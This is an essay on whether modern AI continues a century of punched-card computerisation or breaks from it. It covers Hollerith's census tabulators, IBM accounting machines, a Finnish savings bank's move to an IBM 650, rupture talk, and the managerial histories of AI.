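# From punched-card tabulators to modern AI: one century of computerisation or a break?

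## The machines: from the punched card to the language model

Computerisation is the process by which organisations, and in time daily life, come to depend on machines for data processing, the routine recording, sorting, totalling and reporting of records. Governments and large firms had been using punched-card machinery for half a century by the 1940s, when the electronic computers with which popular histories often begin appeared. Historians disagree about how that earlier machinery relates to artificial intelligence (AI). Under the continuity thesis, AI is a later stage of the mechanised data processing already under way by the 1920s. Under the break thesis, AI, or the electronic computer before it, differs in kind from the earlier machines. Much of the disagreement depends on what each generation of machines could do.

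### One person's record in the census of 1890

The American engineer Herman Hollerith developed his punched-card system for the United States census of 1890. In 1880 clerks had made tally marks in small squares and added them up, a method that Hollerith, in *An Electric Tabulating System* (1889), thought had reached its limit. Clerks could easily count people by sex, but to count them by sex, age and birthplace together they had to go over the same returns again for every new grouping. The 1880 enumerators had recorded the marital status of some fifty million people, but the office never compiled the answers, which Hollerith attributed to a lack of funds. Massachusetts tried another method in 1885, in which clerks sorted handwritten cards, one for each person, into piles. The two million cards weighed about 14 tons.

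Hollerith kept the card but replaced the handwriting with holes. A punched card is a stiff paper card that records facts about one person or transaction as holes in fixed positions, and a tabulator is a machine that reads such cards and counts or adds what is on them. In 1888 the census authorities held a contest between rival methods, using returns from St Louis. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, Hollerith took 72.5 hours to transcribe the data, against 100.5 and 144.5 for the two other entrants. His lead was proportionally much larger in preparing the data for tabulation, where the machine replaced hand copying and he took 5.5 hours, against 44.5 and 55.5.

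The 1890 US census produced its first result, the total population, with a keyboard machine rather than punched cards. Scientific American's *The Census Of The United States* described the machine in August 1890. It had keys numbered from 1 to 20. For a household of six, the operator pressed key 6, which moved one dial forward by one family and another by six people. Fast operators got through 50,000 names a day, and the census office counted the whole country twice this way.

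The cards were used for everything else. In *The Electrical Tabulating Machine*, an 1894 lecture to statisticians in London, Hollerith described a card with 288 possible hole positions, each with its own meaning. A gang punch, a tool with several punches fixed in a pattern, cut the holes for the blacksmith's state, city and enumeration district through five or six cards at once. A clerk then added his personal details with a pantograph punch. She pressed a stylus into the hole labelled "married" on a guide plate, and a linked punch cut the matching hole in the card. Scientific American reported 240 holes in the guide plate, which leaves 48 positions on the card, presumably for the district code. A finished card had about 18 or 20 holes.

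Another clerk laid the card in a press that worked like a waffle iron. When she lowered the top, spring-loaded pins came down on the card. Solid card pushed the pins back, but a pin over a hole went through into a small cup of mercury and closed an electrical circuit. The current drove an electromagnet that moved the hand of a dial forward by one. Each machine had 40 dials. At the end of a run, the clerk wrote down the readings and set the dials back to zero.

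A dial wired to a single hole could count blacksmiths, or people born in England, but not blacksmiths born in England. To count those, Hollerith used relays, which are switches that an electric current opens or closes. Each of the two holes operated its own relay, and current reached the dial only when both relays had closed. More relays allowed longer combinations. The same wiring caught some mistakes. If the punching clerk forgot to mark whether the blacksmith was a citizen or an alien, the card would not register. The question applied only to men over 21, so a woman's card with the same gap would register. A Boston card that strayed into the New York pile would not. Hollerith admitted that these checks could not catch a card that wrongly gave "citizen" for "alien", because its entries were still consistent.

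A sorting box, usually with 24 lidded compartments, stood beside the press. The circuit through the card could also release one lid, for example the one for the blacksmith's age group. The clerk dropped the card in and shut the lid with her right hand while her left put the next card in the press. Once the cards were sorted by age group, she could run each group through again with the dials wired to count other facts. A table far too big for 40 dials could thus be compiled in a series of passes, with people planning the passes and carrying the cards between them.

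### What the machines saved

An experienced clerk could process 80 cards a minute. The Computer History Museum puts the average operator's output at about 7,000 cards a day, which is at least ten times the speed of hand methods but only an hour and a half's work at that top speed. Punching was far slower, at about 500 cards a day. At these rates, the 62 million cards needed some 124,000 clerk-days of punching, and a single pass through the tabulators needed fewer than 9,000. Punching rates improved with practice, but most of the labour probably still went into entering the data by hand.

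The savings are less certain than the speeds. IBM's *The punched card tabulator* credits the system with saving $5 million and more than two years of labour, but IBM, which descends from Hollerith's own company, does not give the baseline for the $5 million. Total spending nearly doubled, from $5,790,678 for the 1880 census to $11,547,127 for the 1890 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Measuring America*. The cost per head rose from about 11.5 cents, calculated from the 1880 figures, to the 18.3 cents given in the Bureau's *Decennial Census Historical Facts*. These totals include the enumerators' pay and the printing, which no tabulator could reduce. But in 1889 Hollerith had estimated that repeating the 1880 compilation by hand for the larger population would cost about $3.1 million in office expenses, which is less than the claimed saving. The $5 million makes sense only by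 comparison with a much more ambitious hand compilation, which the government would probably never have paid for.

Estimates of the time saved also vary, and WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) found figures from six weeks to three years. The most solid figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, which says the office finished publishing the 1890 results 18 months sooner than those of 1880, despite having more data. IBM's statement that the system "finished detailing all the data in two years" can describe only part of the job, since the remaining work continued until July 1897, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About the 1890 Decennial Census*. The government clearly got more statistics for its money. The published reports ran to 26,408 pages, and Hollerith told his London audience that Americans now knew how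 many people in each occupation had been born in England, and how many had English-born mothers.

### From counting people to keeping accounts

The machine of 1890 could only count. A business needs to add, because an invoice is for an amount, and most of the later development followed from that. Columbia University Computing History's *IBM Tabulators and Accounting Machines* lists the models, of which these matter most:

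| Year | Machine | What it offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Census tabulator | Counting only, with each card fed by hand |
| 1896 | Integrating tabulator | Addition of numbers on the cards |
| 1900 | Automatic feed tabulator | Automatic card feed |
| 1906 | Type I | A wiring panel, so that one model could do many jobs |
| 1921 | Type III | A built-in printer |
| 1925 | Type 3-S | Direct subtraction and a removable plugboard |
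| 1928 | Type IV | The 80-column card |
| 1934 | IBM 405 | Letters as well as digits, and a full accounting report |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Another page of the same history, Columbia University Computing History's *Hollerith 1890 Census Tabulator and the evolution of the IBM punch card*, gives 1928 for the first IBM tabulator that could subtract. The 80-column card, which is easier to date, had narrow rectangular holes. Round-holed cards had at most 45 columns, so the new card could hold more, such as a customer number, a date, a department and several amounts. It remained the standard into the 1980s.

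Customers drove much of the tabulator's development. Robertson's *Data processing*, drawing on the historian JoAnne Yates, describes American insurance companies playing rival manufacturers off against each other to get machines that could add, sort quickly and print. A British insurer that had taken over a tabulator firm prompted the addition of letters, which allowed machines to print names and addresses. A railroad was already using Hollerith's system in the mid-1890s to compile freight statistics and audit its accounts. Payroll, billing and inventory followed. Some scientists also used tabulators for calculations, but by the 1920s and 1930s the main use was commercial accounting. Makers generally kept ownership of the machines and rented them out. The Census Office had paid $3 a day for each working tabulator and nothing for one that was out of order, and by the end of 1943 IBM had 10,000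 tabulators on rental.

The plugboard let one machine suit many customers. It was a panel of sockets, and an operator set up a job by running wires between them. For example, if the tax on a payroll card occupied columns 28 to 33, six wires from the sockets for those columns to the sockets of a six-digit counter made the machine add the tax from every card. More wires from the counter to the printer put the total in the right place on the page. With a removable board, the operator could wire a job once and reuse the board every payday. The IBM 405 had more than 1,600 sockets and up to 16 accumulators, the counters that hold running totals, according to Columbia University Computing History's *The IBM 405 Alphabetical Accounting Machine*. It read 150 cards a minute, or 80 when it also printed a line for each.

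Tabulators added numbers by controlling how long a counter wheel turned. Shirriff (2017), in *1950's tax preparation*, traced every wire on a plugboard for the IBM 403, a later machine in the same line, from 1948. The card moved under 80 wire brushes, one per column, with the row of 9s passing first and the row of 0s last. When a brush touched metal through a hole, a pulse ran down the wire and started a counter wheel, which stopped when the 0 row arrived. A hole at 7 therefore turned the wheel seven places. A separate mechanism handled carrying. The board probably calculated employees' yearly tax deductions, but Shirriff had to guess because the variables on a plugboard are not labelled.

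### What a tabulator could not do

What a tabulator did with a card could depend on what the card contained. Hollerith's first machine passed over inconsistent cards. *Hollerith Type 3-S Tabulator* (da Cruz, 2004) describes a 1920s machine that stopped at the end of each group of cards, printed the total, cleared its counters and went on to the next group. On the board Shirriff describes, a circuit compared the employee number on each card with the number on the card behind it, and a mismatch triggered the printing of a subtotal. Switches called selectors could send a number down one wire or another depending on a comparison. Shirriff suspects that such machines could in principle have carried out any computation, given some impractical scheme for punching fresh cards on each pass.

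In ordinary use, though, a tabulator could respond to a result only in the few ways that someone had already wired. It read the cards in the order they were loaded. If a column's total was too high, it could not go back to the start of the deck and run a different procedure. A person had to read the printout, fetch another board and reload the cards. A tabulator also could not change its own instructions, because they were set by wires that the machine could not move. The tabulators of the 1920s and 1930s could not multiply or divide either, but IBM soon sold other punched-card machines that could. Separate equipment could supply missing arithmetic more easily than it could enable a machine to direct its own work.

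### From stored instructions to agents

The stored-program computer removed both limits. It is an electronic machine that holds its instructions in the same memory as its data, so a programmer can set it to any computable task. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked out the principle on paper in 1936, and engineers built working machines in the late 1940s. Before that, operators of electronic computers changed the task largely by resetting switches and cables. An instruction in memory is a coded number, so a program can write or alter other programs. An instruction can also make the next step depend on a result, such as "if the total is below zero, continue from instruction 40". The Census Bureau installed a computer of this kind, the UNIVAC I, in 1951 and began to retire its tabulators. Businesses moved more slowly. Shirriff notes that accounting machines stayed popular into the 1960s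 and that IBM marketed them until 1976.

For most of the computer's history, people have had to write out the rules it follows. In machine learning, a training procedure instead adjusts numbers, called weights, until the program's output fits a set of examples. Suppose a program predicts *y* by multiplying an input *x* by a weight *w*, and that *w* starts at 3. For an example in which *x* is 2 and the right answer is 10, the program gives 6. The training procedure calculates which direction to move *w* to reduce the squared error, (*wx* − *y*)², and takes a small step that way, perhaps to 3.8, which raises the prediction to 7.6. After many steps over many examples, the weight settles where the errors are small. A neural network is a model of this sort with many layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and applies a simple non-linear step to each sum, such as replacing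 negative values with zero. Without that step, all the layers together could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums can. Large networks have billions of weights, which programmers do not choose individually.

A language model is a large neural network that developers train to predict text. They split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next, by minimising the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens). To produce text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. A model with only this training continues a document, and may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore usually train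 it further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its replies and tasks with checkable results, so that it follows instructions. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. The usual design puts a language model inside a loop. An ordinary program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search or a way to run code. The model produces text that names a tool and how to use it. The program carries out that action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then produces the next action. The loop ends when the model's output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit. An agent asked to find out why a company's payroll is wrong might total a column, find that the figure is too high, open last month's file and try a different calculation.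 In a punched-card office, the staff made those decisions between one run and the next.

### Five things that can continue or break

Whether this is one history or several depends on what is supposed to have continued. The historian Thomas Haigh made a similar point about a shorter period in *Chromium Plated Tabulator*, a study of the first computers in the clerical and accounting departments of large American corporations. He distinguished continuity in how firms used the machines from continuity in technology, distribution and production. For the longer period from tabulators to AI, five things need to be considered separately.

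Continuity between tabulators and modern AI can be judged in five respects. The first is the users and the firms, where the early links are clear. Hollerith's company became part of a merger in 1911 that took the name IBM in 1924, and the Census Bureau went directly from tabulators to UNIVAC. The second is the operation, meaning what the machine does to the information it receives. A tabulator and a neural network both add numbers, though how much that resemblance matters is open to question. The third is the rate of improvement, which is separate from the operation because a technology can suddenly improve much faster while its basic operation stays the same, or change its operation without altering the trend in performance. The fourth is the effect on work, including which tasks people lose, which new ones appear, and how quickly. The fifth is the public image, such as the robots and "mechanical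 brains" of newspapers and fairs, which can stay much the same for decades while the machines change completely.

None of these settles the others, and people often confuse the dispute by meaning different ones. Someone who says AI is nothing new may be thinking of IBM's customer list or an old newspaper scare about thinking machines, while someone who says it is entirely new may be thinking of weights that no programmer wrote. Both can have their facts right without yet disagreeing.

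## The case that computerisation began before the computer

Finland's first electronic computer started running in October 1958. Petri Paju, who has written on the country's early computing, holds that its computerisation was already well advanced by then, and the cultural historian Jaakko Suominen begins his account of it in the 1920s. Both support the continuity thesis, Paju by examining how the technology reached the country and Suominen by examining what the public made of it. Like most historians who argue for continuity, they deal with the step from punched cards to computers, so extending their case to AI takes a further argument.

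### What Finns read about the machines

Suominen's dissertation, *Koneen kokemus* ("The experience of the machine", 2003), covers the 1920s to the 1970s. In an interview of the same title, Lahtinen (2003) asked him what computerisation means. He answered that people use computers, data-processing systems, telecommunications and robots more and more widely, and that they also begin to discuss them, tell stories about them and advertise them. By this definition, a society can start computerising before it has any computers.

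Hokka's review *Tietotekniikan mielikuvat populaarijulkisuudessa* (2005) covers research on what kept the accepted place of technology in Finnish culture stable and what changed it, what kinds of users and experts emerged around automatic data processing, and how small personal machines for the home came into use. The main sources were the technology magazine *Tekniikan Maailma*, the popular weekly *Apu*, and *Valitut Palat*, the Finnish Reader's Digest, supplemented by newspapers, films, advertisements, cartoons and archives. Most Finns had hardly any direct contact with computers before the 1980s, so they knew them mainly from material like this.

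Suominen divided the half-century into three periods, which Kultima's *Ihmetyksestä intiimiyteen* (2003) summarised as wonder, integration and intimacy. In the period of wonder, from the 1920s to the mid-1950s, the press described the machines as if they were people. Theatres in Viipuri and Helsinki put on *R.U.R.*, the Czech play that introduced the word "robot", and a youth association built its own robot, Mr Machine-Man, which ran on relays. After the war, "electric brains" appeared alongside robots, and writers began to ask whether humans were still the better thinkers.

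In the 1960s, the period of integration, the dominant image was the System, a hierarchy in which machines would register everything and experts would plan the future. A savings bank's promotional film showed the components of a computer as people working in separate glass booths. Women played the components that did routine work, while men played those that gave orders and did the thinking. The period of intimacy began in the later 1970s, as computers reached offices and schools. Journalists had already been imagining home terminals for banking, study and library loans since the start of the decade.

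Suominen told Lahtinen that he had found slow change and perhaps no sudden turning point. The periods also overlap. Kultima notes that the wonder of the first period still appears in sensational news about computers.

This is good evidence that the public had ideas about thinking machines long before the machines arrived. It is weaker evidence for dating computerisation itself from the 1920s, because what the public imagined doesn't show whether Finnish offices had computerised before 1958. Suominen chose *R.U.R.* as a natural place to begin and said that no great break need have happened then. He read his three magazines from cover to cover only for the 1950s onwards, so the earlier decades rest on a less systematic search. Hokka suspected that his choice of magazines gave a rather masculine version of public opinion. The number of cartoons also calls for some caution, since *Apu* printed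 many about technology partly because its cartoonist, Olavi Hurmerinta, was forbidden to draw politicians.

### A million savings accounts

Finland's central statistical office installed the country's first Hollerith machine in 1923, and by 1955 the country had about 80 punched-card installations, according to *Punched Card Computing Systems*, a history page from Åbo Akademi, a university in Turku. In *National Projects and International Users*, Paju (2008) describes computerisation as "already far advanced" when the first computer arrived, and attributes it to national goals combined with foreign technology and expertise. Some of the installations had become indispensable, as the history of one bank shows.

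When Finland's war with the Soviet Union ended in 1944, the army discharged hundreds of thousands of men. The Postal Savings Bank opened accounts for them and paid in their discharge money. Its bookkeeping machines, which clerks operated one entry at a time, could barely cope, so the bank moved its savings accounts to punched cards. In *ENSI*, a memoir of the bank's machine room, Soisalo recalls that when he was a trainee there in 1954, the room had tabulators, calculators, sorters, collators for merging decks of cards, and machines for copying cards. The cards held every customer's ledger and every deposit and withdrawal, and the machines calculated the interest.

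By the mid-1950s the bank had more than a million passbook holders. About two thousand post offices dealt with the customers, but all the bookkeeping took place in Helsinki, and it was more than a month behind. In December 1957 the bank ordered an IBM 650, a medium-sized computer. Managers hoped to update the accounts every ten days instead of every month, merge several stages of the work, and stop the machine-room staff from growing. The computer arrived with two tabulators attached, and it read both its data and its programs from punched cards. It took over the ledger from the bank's existing machines, and the bank picked its first three operators from the men who ran them.

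If computerisation means depending on machine data processing, this bank had computerised by 1954. It could not have gone back to its old methods without losing track of its customers' money. Paju's description fits the bank well, and it also fits the second buyer, the Social Insurance Institution, which installed the same model in 1959.

However, the Finnish sequence is neat partly by luck. In the mid-1950s, the Helsinki University of Technology had begun building ESKO, which was meant to be the country's first computer. Åbo Akademi's *Universities in Finland Join the Computer Era* explains that punched-card users got a computer running first because of ESKO's problems. If the engineers had finished on time, Finland's first computer would have been a university machine for mathematics that did not come out of a punched-card office. The third and fourth computers, also installed in 1959,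 did technical calculations for an engineering company and a planning consultancy, so a historian who started from those machines would give a different account of where computers came from.

### The same industry and the same jobs

Germany had a similar office technology before the computer, and on a larger scale. Vahrenkamp (2017), in *Die erste Informationsexplosion*, traces the demand for it to the large companies that formed in the late nineteenth century. Head offices needed regular figures from their departments to control them. In 1890, for example, Siemens set up a central office to which its units had to report monthly. The entries followed the same pattern, so managers could split the work into small standard steps and give some to machines. Vahrenkamp calls this rationalisation, and it was worthwhile only where offices had a great many similar cases to process.

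The punched card was one of several machine methods. German firms of the 1920s could not put customers' addresses on their cards, so they bought addressing machines, which printed from small embossed aluminium plates. The lamp maker Osram kept 32,000 employees' addresses this way and in 1927 combined them with figures from a tabulator to print its payroll lists. The Berlin district of Kreuzberg had 290,000 plates for its residents over 14. Vahrenkamp argues that Germany used office machinery about as much as the United States did, although American historians often assume an American lead.

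Vahrenkamp's title means "the first information explosion", a term he takes from the historian Lars Heide and defines as a sudden increase in formalised information when organisations adopt information technology. On his account, there was an abrupt change, but it came in the decades before 1939, when the output was printed tables. This earlier break is compatible with continuity between the tabulator and the computer.

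The evidence that computers continued punched-card work is strongest for the United States. Thomas Haigh's *Chromium Plated Tabulator* builds on work by Martin Campbell-Kelly, JoAnne Yates and William Aspray, who found that the computer industry was largely a continuation of the office-machine industry, particularly its punched-card branch. IBM supplied a huge number of machines to the Social Security Administration from 1936 and finished the Depression as the most profitable American office-machine company. Haigh argues that its later hold on the computer market owed as much to the 1930s as to the 1960s. Some of IBM's customers already processed data on an industrial scale. In 1951, for example, the insurer Prudential employed 600 tabulating staff in 13 installations.

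Haigh also looked at how customers used their computers. In a 1957 survey of American firms, the most common jobs for punched-card machines were sales statistics, payroll and inventory. The same jobs dominated the computers' administrative work. Half of the largest firms, with more than 5,000 office workers, already had a large computer, and all of them still used punched cards. Across the whole sample, a third of firms used punched cards and 0.4 per cent used large computers. Payroll was attractive because it was done every week and much of the data was already on cards. One company chose, on its consultant's advice, to mechanise its existing system unchanged, because the clerks would have enough trouble adapting to the machine.

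Many punched-card men also moved into the new departments and brought their habits with them, although a team from Harvard Business School had advised companies that they were probably too set in their ways to be useful on a computer project. Businesses called the combined activity "data processing", a name that covered both kinds of machine. IBM's revenue from computers did not overtake its rental income from punched-card machines until 1962. Haigh's title comes from a 1967 management book, which reported that many organisations saw data processing as the old tabulating operation with chromium plating.

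### Announcing a revolution

The people who sold computers in the 1950s described something much more dramatic. Haigh examines their language in a later column, *We Have Never Been Digital*. He borrows the term "rupture talk" from the historian of technology Gabrielle Hecht, who used it for the enthusiasm with which France took up nuclear power in the 1950s. Rupture talk is the claim that a new technology is so powerful that it frees people from history. The claim is useful in an argument because, if the past no longer applies, nobody can point to earlier machines that arrived late or did less than their makers had promised.

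Haigh's main example is W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist at Hughes Aircraft, who told his colleagues in 1953 that the coming changes would go far beyond those brought by printing. He said the first firm in each industry to work in milliseconds would "run rings around" its rivals, and few businesses could risk giving it a five-year lead, so most had to start at once. At the time, no American company had used a computer for administrative work. Worthington soon left his job to become a consultant on the subject.

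Companies accepted the argument, and by February 1955 IBM had 99 orders for its large administrative computers, although it had delivered few of them and almost none were doing useful work. Companies justified their orders with feasibility studies, which compared the cost of a computer with that of the clerks and machines it would replace. Nobody knew most of the figures these studies needed. Estimates of how long a program would take to run could be wrong by a factor of ten, and many firms treated programming as a one-off expense. Haigh cites a careful calculation from 1956 in which buying a computer made sense if it lasted ten years, but neither buying nor renting made sense if it lasted five. The Finnish bank retired its IBM 650 after less than four years. The people who carried out the studies also stood to run the new department if the company decided to get a computer.

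Later enthusiasm for the microcomputer, around 1980, and for the internet, in the 1990s, followed the same pattern. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, predicted in 1995 that people's cuff links would communicate by low-orbiting satellite. He was then on the board of Motorola, which was putting billions of dollars into a network of such satellites. The business collapsed within months of its launch in 1998.

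All this is good reason to distrust announcements of a revolution, but it does not refute them. A salesman who profits from a claim may still be right, and so may an AI company that calls its product a turning point. Haigh sometimes goes further. He quotes the sociologist Bruno Latour, who held that revolutions in science or technology never abolish the past, and noted that his own toolbox held both an electric drill and a hammer. But any toolbox mixes old and new tools. If no invention could ever count as a revolution, we learn nothing about computers by saying that the computer was not one.

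IBM also had a financial reason to stress continuity. According to Haigh, it promoted the idea of data processing partly because this kept punched-card equipment important, and IBM was renting out a great deal of that equipment. Suominen found a similar emphasis on continuity in culture, which he called technological inertia. Hokka explains this as the habit of comparing a new technology with older ones so that it feels familiar.

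*Siirtoa vai neuvottelua?* (Suominen 2003) describes both kinds of talk at the opening of the Finnish bank's computer. The finance minister pressed the start button in front of reporters and a newsreel crew, and one newspaper wrote of an electronic brain that could answer 800 questions. The bank wanted to look modern, and the minister said nobody could now accuse it of the old-fashioned ways people expected from state institutions. But the bank also wanted staff and customers to feel safe, so it gave the machine a friendly nickname, Ensi, from the Finnish word for "first". To soften the change, the Social Insurance Institution held a competition among its employees to name its computer, and they chose Sukkela, which means "nimble". Because the same organisations found both stories useful, what people said when the machines arrived cannot show which of the two theses is right.

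### Why the 1920s?

Nothing about the technology itself makes the 1920s a starting point, and businesses could have taken an interest much earlier. JoAnne Yates's study of life insurance, *Co-evolution of Information Processing Technology and Use*, opens with Hollerith showing his tabulator to 25 members of the Actuarial Society of America in 1890. Machine data processing arguably began that year, but its use in one government office is a poor example of a society coming to depend on it. According to Haigh, punched cards spread slowly from actuarial work and cost accounting, and became mainstream in American corporate administration only in the 1930s.

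Smaller organisations may have adopted punched cards even later. A 1958 survey of 42 punched-card installations in Oklahoma City found that most dated from after 1952 and that only one was more than 15 years old. By 1961 the United States had more than 35,000 installations. Punched-card equipment was thus still spreading fast when computers arrived, and many offices must have got their first tabulator after the first business computers were running. This counts against the view that the computer was a sudden replacement, and also against the view that the process was largely complete by the 1920s. The continuity thesis requires only that the process was under way by then, and the examples of Finland's statistical office and Germany's large companies are enough to support that.

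The obvious alternative starting date, 1945, when the first electronic computers were being built, fits science and engineering much better than offices. Almost nothing changed in offices for another nine years. General Electric's payroll computer of 1954 was the first that a private American corporation bought. Vahrenkamp points out that the Americans who developed digital computers from 1944 aimed exclusively at scientific and technical calculation, particularly for the military, whereas punched cards, with few exceptions, served business and administration. The difference remained in 1957, when, according to Haigh's figures, 56 per cent of the computers surveyed did engineering calculations and 38 per cent did payroll. The office machine industry made the computer into a commercial product, but the computer originated largely outside that industry.

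### Ancestors for everything

A more serious objection is that anyone who knows the outcome of a development can find an early beginning for it. Robertson, in *B C, Before Computers*, questions whether the mid-twentieth century was a single moment of rupture and traces the preparations for the digital age back to the invention of writing. In an essay on the book, *Stephen Robertson on the Pre-history of the Digital Age*, he includes the alphabet, Arabic numerals, the typewriter keyboard and even the Renaissance theory of perspective, without which, he argues, there would be no digital images. Each of these was probably necessary. But the alphabet is equally part of the history of the novel, so its place in the history of the computer cannot show that computerisation had begun.

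Historians' choice of ancestors for the computer has also changed with its uses, as Haigh (2018) describes in *Finding a Story for the History of Computing*. People who saw the early computer as a calculating machine traced it back to hand-cranked calculators. Edmund Berkeley, whose popular 1949 book called it a machine for handling information, went back to cave paintings and nerve cells. By the 1990s, scholars were studying the computer as an administrative tool, and they treated punched-card machines and typewriters as its predecessors. Haigh estimates that a new use takes two or three decades to appear in the histories. At the time, he and Paul Ceruzzi were rewriting a standard history so that "the computer" would become something different in each chapter, as new groups of users took it up. Under that plan, the tabulator is one of several ancestors and belongs mainly in the chapter on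 business.

Robertson has a partial answer. He treats writing and the alphabet as things people had to learn first, and he separates the mechanical processing of information from storing and sending it. The history he traces for mechanical processing is much shorter. It has early precursors in seventeenth-century calculators and Charles Babbage's experiments, but a practical start only with Hollerith. He also grants that email, online banking and satellite navigation would have seemed pure fantasy to his parents in the 1940s, which might be an argument for calling the change a revolution.

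The punched-card historians can give a better answer, because their case rests on continuity in contracts, staff and files rather than on resemblance. The bank, for example, fed the same savings accounts to both its punched-card machines and its computer. People also recognised the link at the time. In the 1950s, the Harvard team wrote that automatic data processing was "merely an extension" of punched-card methods. The charge of picking ancestors afterwards therefore mostly fails for business computing up to the 1960s. It has more force against a line drawn straight from the tabulator to a language model, since that line skips the scientific computers and everything that came from them.

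### What a list of customers cannot show

A firm can switch to a different kind of machine while keeping the same supplier and the same task. Soisalo and his colleagues noticed the difference at once. Until then, knowing how to wire a plugboard had been enough, but now they spent their evenings learning flowcharts, programming, binary numbers and Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements. They still had to wire plugboards for the attached tabulators, and the bank stopped using plugboards only when it got its next computer in 1962.

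Ensi's main job at the bank was still the savings ledger, and in 1959 the machine proved too slow even for the ten-day updates that had justified buying it. But the bank also rented out time on it. The army's ballistics office calculated the paths of artillery shells, the shipbuilder Wärtsilä checked the stability of ships, and the meteorological institute compiled weather statistics. Business students played management games on it. In a live television programme it played a simple strategy game against a human opponent and, as far as Soisalo remembers, lost. The operators switched between these jobs by loading a different program, and the bank's customers in the post offices would not have noticed any of this other work.

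Haigh found that companies in the 1950s did little with their first computers that punched cards or clerks could not already do. He does not treat this early use as a limit on the machine. In *We Have Never Been Digital* he calls the computer an exceptionally flexible technology, whose uses spread from scientific calculation to administration, then to communication and entertainment, as it became faster and cheaper. Buyers in 1955 overestimated how soon it would save them money, and probably few of them guessed how many other things it would eventually do.

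The argument about AI has the same gap. Suppose the bank that put its ledger on cards in the 1940s now used a language model to answer its customers' letters, and rented the model from the company that once supplied its tabulators. The supplier's line of customers would be unbroken for eighty years, whether the model only sorted letters into piles or could do every job in the bank.

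## The case that AI is ordinary automation

A line of suppliers and customers connects tabulators to business computers, but it is hard to follow as far as AI. Some scholars therefore argue for continuity on grounds that do not require them to show that language models descend from tabulators. They look at why employers and governments have wanted such machines, what the name "AI" covers, and how long a new machine takes to change the way people work.

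### The division of mental labour

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables for his government. He had read Adam Smith's account of pin-making and divided his staff in a similar way. Five or six leading mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight skilled calculators turned these into starting numbers and instructions, and sixty to eighty others only added and subtracted. Charles Babbage, who described the office in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), noted that most of this last group knew hardly any other arithmetic, and that they made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

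The method of differences reduced the work to addition. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, each 2 larger than the one before. A worker can find the next square without multiplying, by adding 2 to 9 to get 11 and then adding 11 to 25 to get 36. Over a short range, a formula of this kind can also come very close to a logarithm. Babbage designed his Difference Engine, which he never finished, to do these additions in place of de Prony's largest group of workers.

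The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli gives Babbage a central place in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), which argues that the design of the machine came from the organisation of an office. In his account, managers first broke mental work into steps so simple that a person could do them without understanding the whole, and only then could an engineer replace the person. Babbage also explained that dividing a job saves an employer money, because only the difficult parts require a skilled worker's wage.

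Pasquinelli, in *From algorithmic thinking to thinking machines*, extends the argument to AI. He dates automated computation from Hollerith's census machine, decades before Turing's theory. He traces machine learning to the perceptron, a pattern-recognising neural network that the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented in 1957. It combined electrical engineering with a branch of statistics that had developed partly around intelligence tests. Pasquinelli holds that the people who developed both traditions were often responding to states and industries that wanted social control, information processing and cheaper labour. He finds no break in this development, in which the machines came first and both the theories and the popular belief in thinking automata followed.

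The comparison with de Prony's office works better for the tabulator than for a neural network, since people in the census office planned the passes and the machine only did the counting. De Prony's instructions told each worker exactly what to add, and Babbage could build the same steps into a brass machine. A developer who trains a network on translated sentences never learns what steps the translators took, and no part of the network corresponds to a member of staff. Pasquinelli himself says that machine learning automates statistical modelling, not logical reasoning. If so, engineers no longer copy a division of labour that managers have already worked out, and the argument loses its most persuasive part.

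### Herbert Simon and the study of offices

Other historians put management at the centre. *Histories of artificial intelligence*, by Ali, Dick and colleagues, introduced a 2023 issue of the journal *BJHS Themes* subtitled "a genealogy of power". A genealogy in this sense traces the separate practices that people later gathered under one name, rather than looking for a moment of invention. The contributors wrote about the United States, the Soviet Union, Argentina, India, Australia and Brazil. The editors had not expected so many of them to stress managerial techniques over logic and engineering. They concluded that AI extends a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, when the verb "manage" entered English, and that people wrongly treat it as a liberating product of the "Information Age". In their view, the term "AI" is a euphemism for that older project. A period that long invites the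 same objection as Robertson's alphabet, because almost everything in modern government falls within it.

The work of the American political scientist Herbert Simon is a much more direct link. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon argued that nobody in an organisation can weigh every option, so organisations give each member a narrow set of choices and some rules for making them. In 1956 Simon, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw produced the Logic Theorist, one of the first AI programs, which proved theorems in logic. The program could not try every possible proof either, so it used rules of thumb to choose which to try. Jonnie Penn, one of the issue's editors, studied Simon in a 2020 Cambridge dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence*, and relates his work to management science and operations research, the mathematical study of planning that the armed forces and large firms had taken up.

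So at least one founder of AI, Simon, came to the field with a theory of offices. That does not limit what the machines can do, just as the savings ledger did not limit what the Finnish bank's computer could do. Simon's programs also differed from today's systems, because they manipulated symbols according to rules that people had written. Neural networks, as Pasquinelli points out, were the rival approach in the 1950s. Language models descend from neural networks, so the best evidence that AI had a managerial origin concerns the symbolic approach, which has since lost out.

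The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi avoid this problem by comparing what technologies do instead of what they developed from. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026) they place AI in the same broad category as markets and bureaucracies, which already let societies use more information than any one person could hold. They mock forecasters who expect AI to dissolve human institutions. On this view AI could matter enormously, as bureaucracy has, and still be the latest of several such inventions.

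The historians of management want more attention to the workers AI depends on, though their proposals are more for research than for legislation. Ali and colleagues emphasise the unacknowledged workers who label data, moderate content and mine minerals. Pasquinelli calls for a political analysis of an industry that relies on precarious workers in many countries.

### One name for many tools

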